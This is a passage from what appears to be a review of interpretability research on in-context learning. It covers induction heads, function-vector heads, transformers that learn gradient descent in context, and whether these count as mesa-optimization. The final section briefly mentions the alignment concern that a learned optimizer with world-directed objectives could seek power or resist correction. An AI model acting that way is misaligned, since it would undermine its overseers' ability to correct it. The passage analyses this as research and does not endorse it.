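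They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. Eleven tasks came from the same collection as the 26 used to score the heads in this experiment, but were not among those 26. The other eight were new. Each prompt gave the model ten worked examples and one more question to answer.

Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, which in turn did more than removing random heads. With exclusion, most of the damage from removing induction heads disappeared, and in models with more than a billion parameters the remaining damage was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the main induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two ablations widened as models grew. Earlier studies that found induction heads essential to few-shot learning may therefore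 have been measuring the effect of heads that score highly as both types.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, even on new tasks, because they are selected for their causal effect on few-shot answers and then tested on few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are selected only by where they attend in meaningless text. This difference could account for some of the gap between the two kinds of head, but it doesn't explain why removing induction heads from the larger models did no more harm than removing random heads. That result is more damaging to the 2022 claim than the gap is.

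In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, perhaps because the model was too small to develop strong function-vector heads. But Llama 2, the largest model in the study, also had very low function-vector scores. Across all the models, the scores showed no clear trend with size, so the growing importance of function-vector heads appears only in the ablations.

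### Why the two measures disagree

A copying mechanism can solve only some tasks. To complete the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" with "Nairobi", which doesn't appear in the examples, a model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then apply it to Kenya. In ordinary text, however, most of the gain from a longer context comes from names, phrases and topics that recur, and a mechanism that finds their earlier occurrences helps a great deal.

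Yin and Steinhardt found this division when they repeated the ablations using the in-context learning score, which they recommend calling "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. They think their conclusion differs from that of the 2022 study mainly because of the choice of measure.

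*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) found the same split in three models with different designs. The researchers trained an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters and two variants on the same 100 billion tokens. The "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of layers. The "looped" model ran one block of eight layers twice in each forward pass, so it applied 36 layers but had only 28 distinct ones. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the in-context learning score.

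Kapl and colleagues also measured the loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads. Beyond the early tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it by an amount that kept growing with position. Induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model function-vector heads mattered more for the loss even late in the text.

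This can happen because the score is the difference between the loss at an early token and the loss at a later one. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a score of 0.4. If removing function-vector heads adds 0.3 to the loss at both positions, the score stays at 0.4. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the score falls to 0.25. The function-vector heads were more useful at both positions, but only removing the induction heads changed the score. Induction heads may therefore be the main cause of the improvement over a text even if other heads contribute more to the prediction at every point in it.

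How much a transformer relies on induction heads depends partly on how it was built, as well as on its size. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger fractions of induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures. They traced the grown model's larger loss to its training, which had copied early induction heads into many layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

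### Function-vector heads that start as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head across eight training checkpoints in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually for the rest of training.

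Early in training, many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined while their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that a head learns to find and copy, and training later adapts it to do something more useful. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy a great deal. They suggest testing the first explanation by suppressing induction heads during training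 and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop, but they did not run this experiment.

The timing weakens the 2022 argument that a different mechanism in large models would have shown up in the measurements. The in-context learning score reaches its final level early in training and then stays flat, so a mechanism that develops slowly afterwards and mainly improves few-shot accuracy could easily leave the score unchanged.

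A much smaller experiment shows how an abrupt internal change can be hidden. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer attention network, with a small MLP to produce the answer, on a task that copying cannot solve. Each prompt gave four items with their labels and asked for the label of a fifth item. The labels depended on which of three hidden tasks was in force, so the network had to infer the task from the examples. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, and a different circuit formed at each:

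| Accuracy | What the network used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | the new item only, with associations stored in the weights |
| about 75% | the new item and the labels in the examples, ignoring which item each label belonged to |
| 100% | the pairs of items and labels |

The middle circuit works by elimination, which is easiest to see in a simplified version with two tasks. Each item then has two possible labels, one for each task. If one of these already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be the other. With *K* items and four examples, this happens with probability

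$$p = 1 - \binom{K-2}{4}\Big/\binom{K-1}{4},$$

and the network has to guess in the remaining cases, so its accuracy should be *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. For eight items, *p* = 1 − 15/35 ≈ 0.57 and the expected accuracy is about 79%. Networks that the researchers restricted to this circuit closely matched the predictions for 8, 16 and 32 items.

When the network had two heads per layer, the heads specialized in different circuits at the same time, and the jumps in accuracy largely disappeared. Individual attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve is poor evidence that a model kept the same mechanism throughout training. Minegishi and colleagues also looked for the final circuit in GPT-2 XL, a pretrained model with 48 layers. On a sentiment task, labels attended to their own examples more in early layers, and the final token attended to the labels more in later layers. The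 circuit requires this order, but the evidence is only suggestive because the researchers averaged attention over all the heads in each layer and removed none of them.

### What function-vector heads compute

The function-vector score shows that a head's output carries information about the task, but not how the model obtained it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than those in the other ablation studies, solves one simple kind of task. Each prompt gave two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. In an ABA pattern such as "cat dog cat, pen sky pen, lamp tree", the answer is "lamp". With ABB examples, the answer would be "tree". The researchers chose the tokens at random so the model couldn't rely on familiar associations, and it was correct 95% of the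 time.

Yang and colleagues propose a circuit with three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example and mark the last word's role, which is to repeat either the first word or the second. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" attend from the end of the prompt to these marked positions and predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that fills this role in the unfinished example.

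The evidence for the middle stage comes from activation patching. The correct answer is "lamp" for both the ABA prompt above and the ABB prompt "dog cat cat, sky pen pen, tree lamp". If a head carried the answer, copying its output from the second prompt into the first would change nothing. If it carried the rule "repeat the second word", the patched model should answer "tree", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching the symbolic induction heads shifted the output towards "tree", so they carry something like the rule. Removing the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

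Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the model, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, and Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. This conclusion may be too strong, because they calculated both scores on the same ABA and ABB prompts, and both scores measure a head's effect on the answer. A high correlation on one task does not establish that function-vector heads work like symbolic induction heads when a model translates words or names capitals. The researchers also found that the supposedly abstract representations retained some information about the particular words, so the model probably only approximates the circuit they describe.

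Despite these reservations, this is the most detailed account here of how a large model forms a task representation. Each step is a comparison or a lookup. The symbolic induction heads find where earlier examples ended and retrieve the role at those positions, much as an ordinary induction head retrieves a token.

### Where induction heads remain essential

Induction heads still matter a great deal when the answer is in the context and the model has to find which earlier occurrence to copy from. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using sequences built from shuffled chunks. If the chunks are *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, then *c* is followed by *a* in the second chunk and by *b* in the third, so a head that attends equally to every token that has followed *c* cannot reliably predict the next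 one. In a harder version, the order of the chunks also followed repeating patterns.

Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from context. When the researchers set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

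Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the correct continuation as the sequence went on, while those in earlier layers kept attending to any continuation. To find the source of this ability, Saanum and colleagues used linear probes and identified heads whose outputs indicated, with over 90% accuracy, whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. When they removed one of these heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right kind of chunk. This is causal evidence for a link, though only between one pair of heads.

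Saanum and colleagues' result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's. Once the pattern has repeated, every correct continuation in these sequences is already in the prompt, so retrieval can solve the task. Saanum and colleagues also removed all induction heads at once and compared this with removing random heads, so the effect they measured may come partly from losing some heads that have a second function.

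Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found a similar dependence on induction heads in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability of the word that had originally followed it. Removing 100 induction heads instead of one lowered this probability from about 0.4% to 0.02% in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and from 4.3% to 1.4% in Mistral. Llama had little tendency to continue the list even with all its heads intact. Removing random heads often increased the tendency, which suggests that other heads normally suppress it.

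Bajaj and colleagues also gave Llama and Qwen ten-example prompts for copying a list of 14 letters in order. Removing induction heads again hurt performance more than removing random heads. Because this is a few-shot task, the result suggests that which heads matter depends on what the task requires as well as on the measure. Induction heads help when a model has to repeat a sequence, and function-vector heads matter most on tasks like those in Yin and Steinhardt's collection.

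### Strong induction heads do not guarantee better learning

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, training a model to form them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For some models, they inserted synthetic snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets with reversed copies, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of compute.

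The snippets moved induction heads two or three layers earlier in the smaller models, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the best snippet-trained model scored 24.3 on standard benchmarks, and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. The natural-text model was clearly better on a set of simple few-shot tasks like those Yin and Steinhardt used. It also had the earlier and higher induction peaks at this size, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' summary that the snippets reliably increased induction activity.

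Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in accuracy on the simple few-shot tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Forward-copy snippets: induction heads removed | Forward-copy snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
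| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that training on natural text produces a few induction heads that performance depends on, while training on the snippets produces more redundant ones. The drops are larger in the natural-text models at every size. But the effects of random ablations vary widely, and in the smallest model they improved accuracy by 17%. After we subtract the random effect, the 0.5-billion-parameter model with snippets lost more (14.1 points) than the one without (10.4). The claim about redundancy therefore needs more evidence.

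The drops are evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in models of up to a billion parameters. However, Sabry and Belz compared induction heads only with random heads, so some of the effect may come from heads that also carry function vectors. It is more certain from their results that a head can pass the standard test for induction even if the model's few-shot performance doesn't depend on it. This matters for the 2022 study, which relied heavily on that kind of test for its evidence about large models.

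### Induction as statistical estimation

Even the ordinary induction circuit can do more than copy. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences drawn from a five-token vocabulary, in which the probability of each token depended on the two before it. These probabilities changed between sequences, so the network had to estimate them from the prompt.

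A strict induction head would look for places where the last two tokens had occurred before and count what came next. Exact matches are often rare, so these counts are unreliable. The trained networks also used partial matches. In its simplest form, the estimate for the next token *m* is

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta n_s}},$$

where *x<sub>s</sub>* is the token at an earlier position *s*, *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of preceding tokens that match the current context in the corresponding places, and β controls how strongly the head favours closer matches. Suppose the sequence ends in AB. Earlier, AB was followed by C once, and B after some other token was followed by D three times. Ignoring positions with no match, if *e*<sup>β</sup> = 3 then C has weight 9 and D has weight 3 × 3 = 9, so each gets a probability of one half. If *e*<sup>β</sup> = 100, C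 gets about 97%, which is close to strict counting.

A special marker at the start of the sequence lets the network add a fixed amount α to the count of every token. With α = 1 and five tokens, seeing C once gives it a probability of 2/6 and each other token 1/6, so the network doesn't rule out continuations it hasn't seen. This was the optimal way to predict when the researchers generated each context's probabilities independently, and the trained networks came close to it.

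Statisticians used both techniques in language models long before transformers. Redwood Research found that induction heads in two-layer language models fit the textbook description imperfectly. The two techniques may help explain why, although D'Angelo and colleagues studied only small networks on artificial data. The circuit is also a clear case of a learned learning algorithm, because it estimates probabilities from the prompt and can do so almost optimally. It does this only by comparing tokens, adding up weights and dividing, without trying out different sets of probabilities to see which fits best.

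### What this does to the 2022 null finding

The null finding is weaker for large models than it was in 2022, because it relied heavily on the claim that induction heads leave little for a hidden optimizer to explain. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations undermine that claim for few-shot learning. They also suggest that the 2022 methods could miss an important mechanism, because the 2022 study did not identify function-vector heads, which account for much of few-shot accuracy in models within the size range it covered.

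But the newly found mechanisms are not themselves evidence of mesa-optimization in the strict sense. That would require a model to generate several possible answers and use the function vector to rank them, which none of these studies has shown. The vector may simply change how later layers transform the input, even if it could look like an internal objective because "give the opposite" sounds like a goal.

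Yin and Steinhardt's test of function vectors fits this simpler reading. They added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the total into the model while it processed prompts with shuffled answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in most of the models. The inserted vector identified the task, and later layers computed the answer. Because the vector was an average over many prompts, it could not contain the result of a search for the answer to the current question.

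A search could still take place before the vector forms or after the model uses it. For example, a model might represent several possible tasks, score how well each fits the examples, and choose the best. Minegishi and colleagues' network behaves somewhat like this, particularly in the phase when it eliminates one of two labels. But a fixed rule that lowers the probability of any label already in the prompt would achieve the same accuracy, and the researchers did not test whether the network represents or scores the rejected tasks. They could test this by looking for a separate measure of fit for each of the three tasks, raising the one for a rejected task, and checking whether the network switches to that task's answer.

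## Small transformers that learn to run gradient descent

Researchers can sometimes read a complete algorithm from the weights of very small transformers trained on numerical problems, which they could seldom do with the language models described so far. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found one such case, in which the algorithm was gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They concluded that trained transformers can become mesa-optimizers.

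### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *x<sub>i</sub>* and a label *y<sub>i</sub>*, followed by a new input *x* without a label. A linear model predicts the label as *Wx*, where *W* is a matrix of weights. The squared-error loss measures how badly the model fits the examples:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

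One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

where the bracket is the model's error on an example. If *W* starts at zero, each error is just the label with its sign reversed. After one step, the prediction for the new input is therefore

$$\Delta W\,x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

The weights no longer appear in the expression, which is now a sum of the labels, each multiplied by the dot product of its input with the new input.

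An attention head computes a sum of the same form if it skips the softmax, the function that makes its attention weights add up to one. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention, and its output is

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q).$$

If each key is an example's input, each value is its label, the query is the new input, and *P* multiplies by η/*N*, then the head outputs exactly what the linear model would predict after one gradient step.

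For example, suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule "double the input", and the learning rate is 0.2. One step of gradient descent from *W* = 0 gives *W* = 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1, so the prediction for the input 3 is 3. The attention head computes 0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3), which is also 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to the correct answer.

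A second layer can take a second step even though no layer stores *W*, because changing the weights by Δ*W* has the same effect on the loss as keeping the old weights and subtracting Δ*W x<sub>i</sub>* from each label. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the values carry a minus sign, so the head subtracts this amount from every example's label and also updates the entry for the new input. The next layer then takes its step using the errors that remain. At the end, the model flips the sign of the new input's entry to read out the prediction.

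| | Label entry for input 1 | Label entry for input 2 | Entry for the new input 3 | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0.31 |

The second layer adds 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 to the prediction, the same amount that a second gradient step would add by moving *W* from 1 to 1.5. A network with *K* layers can take *K* steps.

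### What training produced

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression tasks, never using the same task twice. Each task had its own hidden linear rule. The layer received ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output, and then a new input whose output it had to predict. It was trained to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

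The researchers compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the learning rate that worked best on average. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made nearly the same predictions, and their predictions changed in nearly the same way when the new input changed. The second comparison is informative because, for a linear model, this rate of change is the weight matrix itself. Two different algorithms can agree on typical inputs, so the researchers ran further checks. They rescaled the trained weights, averaged them with the hand-built ones, and found that the mixture performed as well as either. They also tested inputs from a wider range than in training, where gradient descent with a fixed learning rate does badly, and the trained layer did badly in the same way. When applied repeatedly with a damping factor, the layer reduced the loss just as repeated gradient steps did. After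 one correction of scale, the match was also visible in the weight matrices.

For one linear layer, this is about as complete as interpretability evidence gets. With more layers the match is looser. Trained networks outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, and the researchers could match them only with a variant that they named GD++. Before each step it transforms the inputs by

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j,$$

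where the columns of *X* are the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose *XX*<sup>⊤</sup> has the value 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and γ = 0.1. The inputs shrink to 0.6 of their size in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, so the values become 1.44 and 0.81. Gradient descent is slow when such values differ widely, because a learning rate small enough for the steep direction is too small for the shallow one.

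GD++ with a single γ was enough to match a two-layer network that applied the same weights twice, and averaging the trained and constructed weights worked again. Matching a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer required a separate learning rate and γ for every step, ten numbers in all, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones raised the loss. These deeper networks may well run GD++, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing that plain gradient descent did not fit, and each free parameter makes a good fit less surprising.

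Unlike standard language models, these networks also had no softmax. When the researchers added softmax and the normalization that standard transformers use, the networks still resembled gradient descent, but less closely and only after some changes to the design. Each token also contained both an input and its label, whereas a language model receives tokens one at a time and has to work out which ones belong together. When the researchers gave inputs and labels as separate tokens, a two-layer network first learned to copy each label next to its input and then matched one gradient step rather than two. This network took about ten times as long to train and worked only with softmax in the first layer.

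These small transformers differ from language models most in their training task, which consisted entirely of learning linear rules from examples. To get better at this task, a network has to implement some kind of regression algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that in-context learning in language models works by similar mechanisms, though they expected their results to explain only part of it. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether pretrained models work this way.

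### Learning from sequences alone

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* is a partial answer to the objection about training. In it, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict the next item of a sequence, as language models do, though the items were vectors of numbers. In the simplest version, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so memorizing matrices was useless, and a network could predict well only by estimating the current one from the sequence so far. The researchers proposed that the networks do this by reducing the loss

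$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2,$$

where *s* is an item of the sequence and Φ is the network's running estimate of the hidden matrix.

This requires pairs of neighbouring items, which the input does not supply, so early layers build them. The probing result described earlier showed that the previous token was readable from the current position. The first layer's attention also went almost entirely to the current and previous positions, whatever the data. The researchers then hid part of each vector, so that a single item no longer determined the next. Their theory implied that a network would now have to combine enough past items for the visible numbers to match or outnumber the hidden ones. The first layer did begin to store information from several steps back.

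The later layers are harder to interpret. A single linear attention layer, given ready-made pairs, again learned one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper networks, the researchers proposed that most layers prepare the query and the last one takes a single gradient step. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, the best-fitting weight is the sum of input times label, 10, divided by the sum of squared inputs, 5, so the correct prediction is 6. Linear attention can't divide, but the earlier layers can approach 3/5 by repeated multiplication and addition. They start from *z* = 0 and keep adding 0.1 × (3 − 5*z*) to *z*, which gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and eventually 0.6. With 0.6 as the query instead of 3, a single attention sum of labels gives 2·1·0.6 + 4·2·0.6 = 6.

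The researchers tested this scheme in six-layer linear networks. The weights of each head had so much structure that 16 numbers could replace 3,200 with hardly any loss of performance. The resulting formula was still too convoluted to compare directly with the proposed algorithm, so they used probes instead. The probes decoded both the next item and the specially prepared query more accurately in later layers and with longer context, as the scheme implies.

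The researchers repeated much of this in standard transformers with softmax, MLPs and ordinary tokens. As the context grew, networks with three and seven layers improved almost exactly as three and seven steps of the algorithm did, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the networks. They also replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to reproduce their outputs. From the second layer onward, this made little difference when the vectors were long enough. The first layer, which does the copying, could not be replaced.

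One of the more persuasive findings is an error the trained networks made. The researchers gave them regression examples in the order input, label, input, label. A network that pairs each item with the next will also treat each label as an input whose "label" is the next input, so five examples produce five true pairs and four false ones. The networks' accuracy briefly got worse before it improved, and an exact least-squares calculation with the same false pairs showed the same dip. Putting a trained separator token between examples reduced the problem. Predicting an unusual error supports an account of a mechanism more than predicting good performance does, since any good learner performs well.

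That last point limits the rest of the evidence about standard transformers. Regularized least squares, the endpoint of the proposed algorithm, is close to the best possible predictor for these sequences, so any well-trained network should approximate it, whatever its internal procedure. The next item should also become easier to read out from one layer to the next in any such network. The match between the number of layers and the number of steps is harder to explain without the proposed algorithm. But none of these tests altered the supposed estimate Φ inside a standard transformer to see whether the prediction changed accordingly.

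### An optimizer built in by design

The same study introduced a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem outright. A two-layer network with ordinary attention followed by a mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues redesigned the layer so that it could train efficiently on modern hardware, and built language models with up to a billion parameters around it. At every position each head finds

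$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_{t'\le t}\zeta_{tt'}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top}),$$

where ζ lets the layer gradually forget old tokens and the last term penalizes large weights. A standard numerical method, conjugate gradient, finds the solution in a series of steps. When the models are in use, it can stop once the remaining error is small enough, so some tokens take more computation than others.

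Engineers wrote MesaNet's solver, so it is not a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. Training determines only the keys and values, which define the regression problem to be solved. MesaNet models predicted text better than transformers of the same size and general design, though transformers were still better at recalling details from the context. The sequence study had suggested that such an improvement would support the idea that ordinary transformers run a cruder version of the same procedure. The support is weak, because a useful new component should help just as much if ordinary transformers run no such procedure.

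MesaNet could be more useful as a test case, because the researchers know its optimizer's location and objective. A method for detecting hidden optimizers in language models should be able to detect this one.

### Other accounts of the learned algorithm

For a single linear layer, theory explains why training ends at gradient descent. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that takes one gradient step with a separate learning rate for each direction of the input. If the inputs have variance λ<sub>i</sub> in direction *i* and the prompt has *n* examples, that rate is

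$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With variances of 4 and 1 and ten examples, the rates are about 0.20 and 0.63. With unlimited examples they would be 0.25 and 1. The layer therefore takes larger steps in directions where inputs vary little, and smaller steps overall when it has few examples. When the variance is equal in all directions, this is ordinary gradient descent. The results are weaker for deeper networks. With two layers, Ahn and colleagues had to restrict the form of the weights, and with more layers they proved only that certain gradient methods, including one equivalent to GD++, are points where training could stop.

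These rates depend on the training data and are fixed in the network's weights, so the base optimizer sets the step size during training. The architecture also leaves few alternatives to gradient descent. A linear attention layer can only output sums of values weighted by dot products, and the best such sum for this task is a gradient step. This makes the result less surprising and less informative about what a less constrained network would learn.

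Softmax gives a network more freedom, and Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, examined what one softmax layer does with it. In their main experiments, each prompt contained 100 labelled points on a sphere, divided among five classes, and one new point to classify. The trained layer closely matched a formula in which each class *c* receives the score

$$c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} e^{x_i^{\top}x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i^{\top}x/\sigma^2}}.$$

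Examples near the new point count most, σ sets how quickly their influence falls with distance, and *c*<sub>η</sub> sets how confident the answer is. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as one step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a linear model after mapping the inputs into a much larger set of features. The step size depends on the prompt and the new point, and is smaller when many examples lie close to that point.

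The algebra is correct, but the description uses the term "gradient descent" loosely. Normally one fits a model and then applies it to any number of new inputs, but here each new input has its own learning rate. The formula is more simply read as a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity, which is close to how induction heads estimate probabilities in the small networks of D'Angelo and colleagues. Some of the trained layers instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels.

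*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) used a different kind of test, altering prompts so that a network would give a specific wrong answer. For one gradient step, a formula gives the necessary change. In the example above, changing the first label from 2 to 22 makes the prediction 0.1 × (22·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 9. With the same altered prompt, two gradient steps predict 13.5 and exact least squares predicts 18. An attack designed for one algorithm therefore misses its target on another, even if both algorithms agree on normal prompts.

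Attacks designed for one gradient step succeeded on trained single-layer linear networks. On standard transformers with softmax and MLPs, they caused large errors but did not produce the intended answers at any depth tested. Anwar and colleagues also compared these transformers with exact least squares, which earlier researchers had proposed as the algorithm the transformers run. When an attack on a transformer targeted an answer far from the true one, the transformer and least squares responded very differently to the altered prompt. Attacks designed for least squares affected some transformers much as they affected least squares, but not others. Attacks transferred between transformers with three or six layers. They transferred much less well between larger ones, even when these had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting point.

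These results are strong evidence against the claim that standard transformers take a single gradient step on regression problems. They are weaker evidence against the claim that deep networks take many improved steps, because Anwar and colleagues did not derive attacks for GD++ or for the algorithm in the sequence study. The least-squares comparison tests this second claim more directly, since many steps would approach the least-squares solution. But attacks use extreme values, and a softmax layer that is almost linear on ordinary prompts may not be on an outlier. A network could therefore approximate least squares well in its usual range and still fail differently outside it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not mechanistic and cannot show whether two networks run different algorithms or the same one with different parameters.

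### An induction head as a gradient step

The regression study suggested that an induction head could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. The mathematics in *MesaNet* makes this easy to see. Consider an associative memory, a matrix Φ that should return an item *v* when multiplied by its cue *k*. A classic loss for such a memory is

$$\ell(\Phi)=-v^{\top}\Phi k,$$

which falls as the output Φ*k* lines up better with *v*. Its gradient is −*vk*<sup>⊤</sup>, so a gradient step simply adds a multiple of *vk*<sup>⊤</sup> to the memory. After one step for each earlier token, starting from zero, a query *q* retrieves

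$$\Phi q=\beta\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q),$$

where β is the step size. This is linear attention again. Von Oswald and colleagues derive it for linear attention in general, and it applies to an induction head as soon as the keys and values are the right ones.

In the earlier example, "James Bond smiled. James", the previous-token head supplies "James" as the cue for the item "Bond". The other pairs are "Bond" with "smiled", "smiled" with the full stop, and the full stop with the second "James". If the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, the query "James" matches only the first cue, and the memory returns "Bond". Real induction heads use softmax, which makes the match sharper. The kernel version of gradient descent covers that case too.

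Whether a network with an induction head contains an optimizer depends on whether its computation is written as a gradient step. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads and reported no evidence of mesa-optimizers. Under the regression study's interpretation, the same two-layer circuit is a small instance of mesa-optimization. The papers agree about the circuit but use "mesa-optimization" in different senses, and the broader sense includes nearly everything that attention can do. Any linear attention layer, even one with random weights, can be described as taking a gradient step if the loss can be chosen freely.

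Starting from zero, one step on the memory loss gives the same attention sum as one step on the squared-error loss, so a single step doesn't determine the loss. Dragutinović and colleagues show that the same is true of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, because the terms that differ have no effect on the predicted probabilities. The losses give different results only after further steps. For the input 3 in the example above, three steps on the squared error give predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Three steps on the memory loss give 3, 6 and 9, and the predictions continue to grow without limit because that loss has no minimum unless one adds a penalty on large weights.

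In the sequence study, von Oswald and colleagues draw a narrower distinction than the regression study did. They identify their pairing layer with the first half of the induction-head circuit, but distinguish the step that follows. An induction head averages what followed the most similar past cases. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), that average must lie between 2 and 4, so without rescaling it can't give the correct label 6 for the input 3. Least squares can, because it fits a rule and extends it. The difference grows with the number of dimensions because close matches become rare. In the researchers' simulations, the error of similarity-weighted averaging rose with the length of the vectors, while that of least squares hardly changed.

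### Does gradient descent in context qualify?

When the regression study appeared, alignment researchers argued online about whether it was evidence of real mesa-optimizers. The case in favour is that gradient descent on a loss is the standard example of the search that the strict definition requires. Gradient descent also trains the network, and people readily call it an optimizer there, although it has no plans and seeks no power. Refusing the label to the same procedure inside the network would add a condition that the definition lacks. The result also matters to anyone who doubted that training could produce any kind of optimizer.

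Some sceptics accepted this but replied that it matters little for safety. They argued that the danger in mesa-optimization comes from objectives that concern consequences in the world, since a system with such an objective may seek power or resist correction. Minimizing squared error on ten examples gives a system no reason to do either. This objection leaves the question of definition open.

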